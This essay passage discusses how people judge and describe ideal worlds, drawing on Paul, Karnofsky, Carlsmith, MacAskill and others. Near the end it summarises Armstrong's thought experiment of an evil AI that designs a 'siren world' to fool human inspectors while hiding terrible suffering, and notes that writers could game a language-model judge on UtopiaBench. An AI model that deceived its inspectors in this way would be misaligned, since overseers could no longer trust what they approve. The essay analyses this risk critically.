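Even a reader with stable preferences might not be able to use them to judge a utopia. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have already done it tell you that they love it, and that you can't understand what it's like until you try.

Paul thinks you can't know what some experiences are like until you have them, and that having them changes what you care about. Her main real example is having a first child. People normally make a decision by imagining how each option would turn out and asking how much they would like it. Someone choosing whether to become a vampire can't imagine what that would be like, and doesn't know whether to judge it by their present tastes or the tastes they would have afterwards.

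Suppose Marta rates her home 7 and a utopia 4. She moves to the utopia anyway, and ten years later she rates it 9 and her old home 3. Each time, she might have given the same scores however the question was worded. The scores still don't tell us whether she was right to move, because we would first have to decide whether to trust the earlier or the later ones. When she gave the later scores she had lived in both places, but an Epsilon conditioned to love sewage work would also be pleased with his life. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what their new life and new preferences would be like.

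The difficulty is greater for utopias that would change people more. A four-hour working day in a familiar town would leave most people much as they are, so they can judge it fairly well now. They can't do the same for a world where they would have far more powerful minds.

One reply is that the preferences that matter are those people would have if they knew more. The philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, an unwell traveller who longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink something clear instead. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a larger version of this idea as a goal for powerful AI, which would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

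On this view, a reader could have a preference about ideal worlds without yet being able to state it. Most people can't say offhand what 17 × 23 is, but the answer is 391 even before they work it out. Their preferences about utopia might similarly follow from their values and the facts, even if their first attempts to state those preferences are inconsistent.

The philosopher David Sobel raised a problem for this reply in 1994. To compare lives properly, someone would need to know what each is like from the inside, but the experience of some lives depends on not knowing about the others. For example, nobody who remembers being a film star can experience Amish life as a woman who has never considered another way of living does. But someone who forgets each life before trying the next can't compare them.

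### The same arguments in a different order

Better information may also fail to produce a single answer. Two people could start with the same values, hear all the same arguments and finish with different opinions.

For example, imagine a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means a good life is completely calm and 10 means it is full of challenge. Marta starts at 5. She takes an argument seriously only if its conclusion is within 3 points of her current opinion, and if she does, she adopts that conclusion. One essay argues for 3 and another for 7.

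If Marta reads the essay on calm first, she moves to 3. The essay on challenge is now 4 points away, so she dismisses it and stays at 3. If she reads them in the opposite order, she ends up at 7. Rereading both wouldn't change her position, because she would reject the same essay each time. Whether she prefers the idle world or the busy one therefore depends on which essay she reads first.

An ideal thinker might weigh both essays equally whichever came first. But people disagree about how to think well about values, and some would say that a person should use what they have already learned to judge the next argument. Slovic similarly says of patients choosing a medical treatment that "quite different justifications could be equally legitimate" if the patients have thought them through carefully.

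Even if this objection is right, people would still have many stable preferences. Marta would presumably prefer a world without malaria to the same world with it, whatever she read. If the order of her reading changes her answer only when she compares the calm world with the challenging one, she has a stable preference about malaria but none between those two worlds. That would fit the pattern that people agree on removing evils but have trouble choosing a complete way of life.

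### A study that could separate the explanations

The surveys of ideal worlds never asked the same people twice, and they let readers imagine whatever they liked. A better study would make sure that readers had the same world in mind, change the wording and order of the questions, and ask again weeks later. It could work like this:

1. Readers see short summaries of three utopias and of a real, well-loved town with its name removed. They rate each one and say what they picture, such as how busy people are and whether anyone can leave.
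2. They read a full guide to each place and take a quiz on it. The researchers correct any mistakes until everyone agrees on the facts.
3. Readers rate the places again. Some learn that nine in ten residents stay for life, and others that one in ten leave. The researchers also shuffle the order of the places, and ask some readers for scores and others to choose between pairs.
4. A month later, the same readers look at the guide again and answer again without seeing their old answers. Half get the same wording as before and half get a different one.

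It would also help to give some readers a version without the suspected defect, such as a *Walden Two* in which members may discuss the code freely. Others should get a new story each week about ordinary life in one of the utopias, so that the place becomes more familiar to them.

| Explanation | Full guide instead of a summary | New wording, same facts | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor description | Ratings rise a lot, for the real town as well | Little change | Ratings stay high |
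| Real defect | Ratings stay low or fall, unless the researchers remove the defect | Little change | Ratings stay low |
| Unfamiliarity | Ratings rise a little, and least for the strangest world | Little change | Ratings rise among readers who got the weekly stories |
| Unsettled preference | Ratings may move either way | Ratings change, and some readers reverse their order | Many individuals change their answers, even if the averages don't |

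If the incomplete-description model is right, ratings of the summaries should also follow what readers say they picture, and most of the effect of wording should disappear once readers all know the same facts. If rewording still changes the ratings after that, differences in what readers picture can't be the main reason.

The study would need about 250 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on a 10-point scale, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 2. Because people's answers vary even about familiar things, the readers could also rate some ordinary holidays and jobs on both occasions for comparison. If their scores for utopias changed no more than their scores for holidays, it would be odd to say that only their preferences about holidays were stable.

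The month's gap matters because after only a week people may remember their score and repeat it. It would also show whether any effect of the wording fades, like the shifts Simon and colleagues found, or lasts, like some of the changes in political opinion. To test whether reflection leads to one answer, the researchers could give all the readers the same essays for and against each world, in different orders. If the groups still disagreed a month after reading all the essays, better information alone would be unlikely to settle the matter.

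No version of this study could measure how readers would feel after ten years in one of these places. To find out, somebody would have to build one and let people move in, free to leave if they wanted.

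## How should an ideal world be described, if at all?

Until somebody builds an ideal world, people can know it only through descriptions, and writers have tried several ways of avoiding the usual complaints. The table shows how each might be used to describe a world where nobody is lonely against their will.

| Strategy | What the reader might be told | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the present | It's your own street, but anyone who wants company has it | Easy to picture and hard to object to | Unambitious |
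| Point beyond description | Your closest friendship only hints at what is possible | Ambitious, and leaves daily life open | Almost nothing to picture or criticise |
| List improvements | Less shyness, more time for friends, kinder families | Readers can take the items one by one | The items may not fit together |
| Refuse to describe it | People should not be lonely as they are now | Leaves the future to the people in it | Nobody can tell whether a plan would work |
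| Describe a good position | A society that can find out why people are lonely, and change | People with different ideals can agree on it | Says little about how anyone would live |

### Starting from today

Karnofsky describes a range of utopias, from a world without cancer to one where everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time, perhaps by reliving one lovely moment for ever with no memory of having lived it before. He doesn't expect anybody to want the second, but includes it to show how far a utopia could depart from the present. He hopes each reader will find some point in between that they would like.

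Karnofsky describes two such points. In the first, nobody has to work to stay healthy and comfortable, and people can spend their time on art, games and science, which have become far more ambitious. One "song" is a simulation in which you live the first fifty years of somebody's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce, and then walk into a bar where the band is playing exactly the right tune. People still compete for fans, envy each other and laugh at each other's taste. The second is the same except that meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer, so they suffer less when they fail and are less jealous. He thinks this makes the world sound a little duller and more alien.

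This comparison is cleaner than most in this subject because the two worlds differ mainly in how calm people are, whereas two utopian novels differ in many ways. A reader who likes only the first world can therefore tell what put them off the second. But Karnofsky's range has only one dimension. Someone whose ideal is a farming village without modern machines wants neither today's world with fewer diseases nor anything on the way to constant pleasure.

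Karnofsky then imagines a waiting room with four doors, each leading to one of these worlds. People choose a door and a rule for reconsidering. They might keep a secret pass code that brings them back whenever they like, or forget the waiting room and find themselves there again after ten years. They live long enough to try each world at least twice, for 60 or 70 years at a time, and anyone can design another world and add a door. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, though he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds.

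The four doors improve on Nozick's framework in one respect. Nozick's communities could raise people who never think of leaving, but a scheduled return makes everybody consider it. But someone who comes back after ten years of constant pleasure will probably ask for more, and we then face Paul's problem of whether to trust their earlier preferences or their later ones. Families would also complicate the choice. Many people in Weijers's survey would enter an experience machine only if their family and friends had done so, and a woman whose husband and children prefer the second door may not feel free to take the third.

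Karnofsky expects the world to improve through many separate decisions, and he isn't proposing that anyone build the waiting room. His example is sex. Many people now treat it about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do, but people who want to be monogamous rarely face pressure to stop. A description of the whole change would have alarmed Huxley's readers, partly because they would have imagined everyone changing.

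### Pointing past what words can show

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides visions of utopia into concrete and sublime ones. Concrete visions have human-scale details, such as his friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Carlsmith worries that such visions are much too small. He quotes Bostrom's joke in which great apes, deciding whether to evolve into humans, list "a lot of bananas" among the advantages. The apes would have been right about the bananas but missed music, science and nearly everything else. Carlsmith doesn't mind that concrete visions fail to appeal to everybody, and thinks Omelas sounds quite nice without the child.

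Sublime visions present the best futures as beyond our understanding. They avoid the apes' mistake, but Carlsmith worries that they can lose all their content. A heaven where angels sing hymns and you see your family again is concrete, but you may dislike hymns. Eternal union with God in perfect love is sublime, which makes it hard to dislike but also hard to look forward to. A sublime hell has the same problem, since separation from God sounds much less frightening than torture.

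Carlsmith's favourite sublime utopia is Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), in which a possible future person writes to a human alive today. The future person asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, compares the memory to a fading photograph, and treats it as proof that a higher kind of life is possible. This is a clever answer to the complaint that utopias are homogeneous, because each reader supplies a different moment.

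Carlsmith thinks it is fair to call the best experiences people have had "proof" that life can be at least that good. He also thinks life could be far better, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and other minds could be much larger. He admits that this second claim might be wrong if human values turn out to be too limited for us to care about anything so much deeper than what we have now.

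How good a minute feels is also poor evidence of how good a century like it would feel. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. If he meant five seconds, he was valuing each second of bliss at more than 60 million seconds of ordinary life. They doubt that he would have made the trade. Even if he would have, the research on adaptation gives us reason to wonder whether he would have valued the same bliss as highly in its second year.

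The letter is also too vague for readers to check its world against their values. They know only that it is better than their best day, and a swindler could write much the same letter about a terrible place.

### Lists and comparisons

Richard Ngo, who has written about the future of AI, takes a more modest approach and lists ways life could improve, grouped under individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole. He thinks writers enthusiastic about technology dwell on health, intelligence and pleasure, and forget that most people find meaning in one another. So his list includes an end to loneliness, friendships that last for thousands of years, and a society where nobody is at the bottom of every hierarchy.

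Ngo hesitated to publish the list because it seemed naive and didn't form a single story. He decided that the lack of a single story was a strength, since grand stories are more seductive but more likely to miss the point. He separately lists changes he is unsure about, such as whether people would be better off with almost total privacy or hardly any secrets, and whether they would merge their minds or value their separateness even more.

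Readers would probably like a list more than a story, since single features scored higher than whole utopias in Karnofsky's survey. But a list can hide conflicts that a story would expose, because a novelist has to decide how the characters spend their time. Ngo, for example, wants to end violence and the worst kinds of suffering, but he also wants people to trust one another deeply, and he suggests that a lack of shared adversity may be one thing that stops them. He points out another conflict himself. Wealth may damage the friendships he wants, because people who need less time to meet their needs can spend more of it competing for status. He says he doesn't know how to solve this.

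The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath suggested more than a century ago that social scientists should design groups of utopias and compare them. Linsbichler and Ferreira da Cunha (2023), in *Otto Neurath's Scientific Utopianism Revisited*, explain that he likened utopias to engineers' designs, which can be worth studying even if no one can build them yet. The method also applies to small reforms. A new health centre may do little good unless the town also improves its sanitation and buses and tells people what the centre can treat. A list with the item "better health care" would leave out these other changes.

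Linsbichler and Ferreira da Cunha treat a utopia as part of a thought experiment that shows that some of our beliefs conflict. Karnofsky's world of constant pleasure, for example, shows that these four claims can't all be true:

1. Only people's happiness makes a world good.
2. A world of constant pleasure is possible.
3. If the first claim is true, that world would be better than ours.
4. That world would not be better than ours.

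We can't tell from the description which claim to give up. Someone like Pearce might give up the fourth, and most of Karnofsky's readers would presumably give up the first. A utopia used this way doesn't have to appeal to anybody. An unattractive one may be more useful, because it makes people work out what they think is missing.

### Refusing to draw the picture

Orwell wanted socialists to offer a direction and leave out the details. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had taken a similar view in the nineteenth century, and Marx declined to write recipes for the "cook-shops of the future". Among earlier socialists, Charles Fourier had planned his communities' working days hour by hour, and Robert Owen had specified cooling-off periods for couples who wanted a divorce. In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, Leopold reconstructs three arguments for refusing to draw up such blueprints and rejects all three.

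The first objection is that blueprints are undemocratic, because future people should decide how to live. Engels expected a new generation not to "care a damn" about what his own generation thought they should do about relations between the sexes. Leopold replies that a plan doesn't force anybody to follow it. A tourist may read in a guidebook that no trip to Paris is complete without the Eiffel Tower, but one who hates heights can stay on the ground, and may still be freer for knowing what is there. This seems right when there are several guidebooks. But if people partly form their preferences while reading, as Slovic thinks, a single vivid plan could influence them more than Leopold allows.

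Marx also argued that a useful blueprint would require knowledge nobody has. In 1881 he wrote to a Dutch socialist that no one in France before 1789 had any idea how the middle classes would carry out their demands. Leopold agrees that detailed predictions will be wrong but denies that this makes plans useless. People plan their lives fifteen years ahead without foreseeing a job offer or a death in the family, and the plans still help as long as they are willing to change them.

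The third argument is that nobody needs a blueprint because the new society is already growing inside the old one. The workers have to deliver it, as a midwife delivers a baby, but they don't have to design it. Leopold objects that Marx and Engels never explained what would make good institutions develop by themselves, and that nothing since has made this more likely. He suspects that some twentieth-century disasters happened partly because revolutionaries hadn't thought enough about what would replace the society they were destroying. Popper blamed people who had a plan for everything, and he and Leopold could both be right, about different disasters or even the same one.

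Leopold adds that besides guiding people who want to build an ideal world, descriptions of it can console or amuse people, criticise the present, or keep tired campaigners going. At the start of *News from Nowhere*, Morris's hero wants a glimpse of the future society rather than instructions for building it when he goes home from a political meeting wishing he could "see a day of it".

The German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Ernst Bloch discussed a stricter refusal to describe utopia in 1964. Adorno connected the ban on picturing utopia with the biblical commandment against graven images. He thought that we can't say what the right society would be like, but that identifying what is false in the present one points towards what should be. He was also unimpressed by the utopian dreams that had already come true. People had television and could travel faster than sound, he said, but weren't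 happy about it, as if the best part of the dream had been forgotten.

Adorno saw that a goal stated only in negatives becomes less and less definite, and that the ban on picturing utopia may end up discrediting the wish for one. Bloch was more willing to look for hints of utopia in art and daydreams. He quoted a line from a Brecht opera, "Something's missing", and thought that people could feel this strongly without being able to say what was missing.

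Describing an ideal world by what it lacks has an advantage, since the popular features that Karnofsky quotes from his survey were all things that would be absent. But an empty planet has no hunger or violence either, so a writer eventually has to mention something good that the ideal world contains.

### A good position instead of a destination

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes describing a stage on the way to an ideal world. A viatopia is a society that is not yet close to the best it could be but well placed to get there, even if nobody knows what the best would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can agree to climb to higher ground before they agree on where to go. MacAskill is thinking mainly of the arrival of AI far more capable than any human, which he expects to raise many huge problems at once.

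MacAskill borrows an idea from Rawls, who called health, freedom and wealth "primary goods" because rational people want them whatever else they want. He suggests that a society's primary goods include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win over time, and make these arrangements hard to overturn.

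A monk and a robot enthusiast could both want most of this, whereas no detailed utopia would appeal to both. But the items aren't entirely neutral. People who dream of a simple life close to nature may not want abundance or new technology. Making an arrangement hard to overturn closes off some futures, which conflicts with the aim of keeping them open. Somebody also has to design the debates in which the better arguments are supposed to win, and that design may not be neutral either.

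A commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a copy of the essay on an internet forum, asked when this approach would recommend anything different from solving the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill's example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first. He fears that people who take one problem at a time will choose the faster cures. That is a real risk, though a careful reformer could count a possible catastrophe among the urgent problems.

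The same commenter suggested that markets might serve as a viatopia if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harms such as pollution. Another replied that the relevant theorem in economics guarantees only an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Such an outcome could include one person with a wonderful life and eight billion who were miserable. The first commenter agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

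*No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Moorhouse, helps explain his reluctance to name a destination. Besides the mistreatment of digital beings, it describes other ways a free, rich and happy future could lose most of its possible value. For instance, the citizens might be wrong about what makes a life go well. They could fill the world with blissful beings who have no friends and understand nothing, or with accomplished beings who enjoy very little. On some theories of well-being the first would be a terrible waste, and on others the second would be, but the citizens might be satisfied either way.

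They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If a book about this utopia gave each factor a chapter, five of the six chapters would describe something splendid, and a reader could easily miss the problem in the other.

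The conclusion depends on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, the weak one would lower the total by at most a sixth. Some goods do seem to multiply, since freedom is worth little to someone who is never conscious. Others don't, since a city's music is still worth hearing if its buses are late. So the model shows how one hidden flaw could ruin an attractive world, but it doesn't show that most flaws would.

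*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, compares a guarantee of their "common-sense utopia" with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of human extinction within a few hundred years. Most of us would take the guaranteed utopia. By their definition of value, that means we think it is more than a tenth as valuable as the best future. They think this intuition is mistaken, partly because the best future might fill billions of galaxies. A commenter doubted that the answer should change what anyone does now, since people would have to make AI safe either way.

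In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader named Rafael questioned whether to aim for the best future at all. The essay under discussion compares eutopia to an island that an expedition is trying to reach. Rafael preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse water, and wanted to improve the ship even if it never reached the island. After all, Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think the expedition will probably miss. Moorhouse replied that nobody has to take whatever course gives the best chance of a great future, and that he hoped the two approaches would usually lead to similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. He added that a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be wildly better than ours, and that all the joy in it would be real.

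### Worlds that look too good

Most of these writers worry that good worlds sound bad, but the philosopher Stuart Armstrong worries that a terrible world could sound good. He imagines an evil but very intelligent AI that has to design future worlds and submit them to human inspectors, who will approve the one they like best. The AI would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but contains terrible suffering in places the inspectors don't think to check. Such a world might seem strange and a little frightening at first, then slowly confirm the inspectors' deepest ideas about what makes a life worthwhile. Readers who have learned to distrust immediately appealing utopias might find that version especially convincing.

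Armstrong then considers the case without an AI. If siren worlds are possible, people who searched through every possible future for the most appealing one could choose a siren world by accident. They would be even more likely to choose a "marketing world", which hides no great evil but is arranged to impress inspectors at the expense of everything else. People in a truly good world wouldn't keep saying how happy they are in case someone is watching. Karnofsky's suspicion of the smiles he imagined in *Walden Two* would be useful for judging marketing worlds.

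Armstrong's remedy is to search less thoroughly. Suppose a million possible worlds include 10,000 good ones that would pass inspection and ten deceptive ones that would score higher than any of them. Inspectors who check all million and choose the highest scorer will always pick a deceptive world. If they choose at random from the worlds that pass, the risk is about 1 in 1,000. If they check only 1,000 random worlds and take the best, the risk is about 1 in 100, and they will usually have around ten good worlds to choose from.

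These numbers are invented, and good worlds may be much rarer. Armstrong thinks a random sample of a thousand worlds would probably contain none worth having. He suggests considering only the roughly 33 million futures that could follow from, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions. A commenter objected that accepting a lower score doesn't make a world better in the ways the inspectors forgot to check. That is true, but Armstrong's aim is to avoid the worlds that fool people, not to find the best one.

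No novelist has searched through millions of worlds, so an appealing book is unlikely to describe a siren world. But a writer who keeps revising a utopia until test readers love it is doing a similar search on a small scale, and the revisions may improve the description without improving the society. The appeal of a description is therefore weak evidence of whether the world it describes is good or bad.

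UtopiaBench, a website that its creator announced on an internet forum, ranks visions of the future by how good, specific and plausible they are. The creator argues that beliefs about the future can be self-fulfilling, and that people who worry about AI have described many disasters but few futures worth wanting. The site uses Elo scores, a chess rating system in which each vision gains points by winning comparisons with others. Visitors can vote, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, automatically scores new entries.

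The top entry at the start was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which also makes Claude. This may be a coincidence, but it's awkward, and the site's creator didn't think the essay was a great vision of utopia. One reader strongly advised against using a language model as a judge. The creator replied that the model's votes were only meant to get the site started and would count for little once more people voted, and was willing to turn them off. The votes also raise Armstrong's problem, because writers could submit version after version until they found what won the model's votes.

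Human votes wouldn't solve everything, because a single ranking can hide what people want. Imagine three voters and three worlds:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Green city | City of robots | Monastery |
| Piet | City of robots | Monastery | Green city |
| Marta | Monastery | Green city | City of robots |

The green city beats the robots by two votes to one, the robots beat the monastery, and the monastery beats the green city. All three worlds would end up with about the same Elo score, although each is somebody's favourite.

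Readers also disagreed about what an entry should contain. One wanted every entry to explain, with dates, how people would make AI safe and stop a few of them from seizing power, so that any gaps would be obvious. Another thought a good argument for preferring one future to another was valuable even if it didn't say how to get there. A third suggested asking the model to rate each society as if it could turn out to be any of its members. That would help with Omelas, because Le Guin tells us about the child, but not with a siren world, whose description would leave out any such victim.
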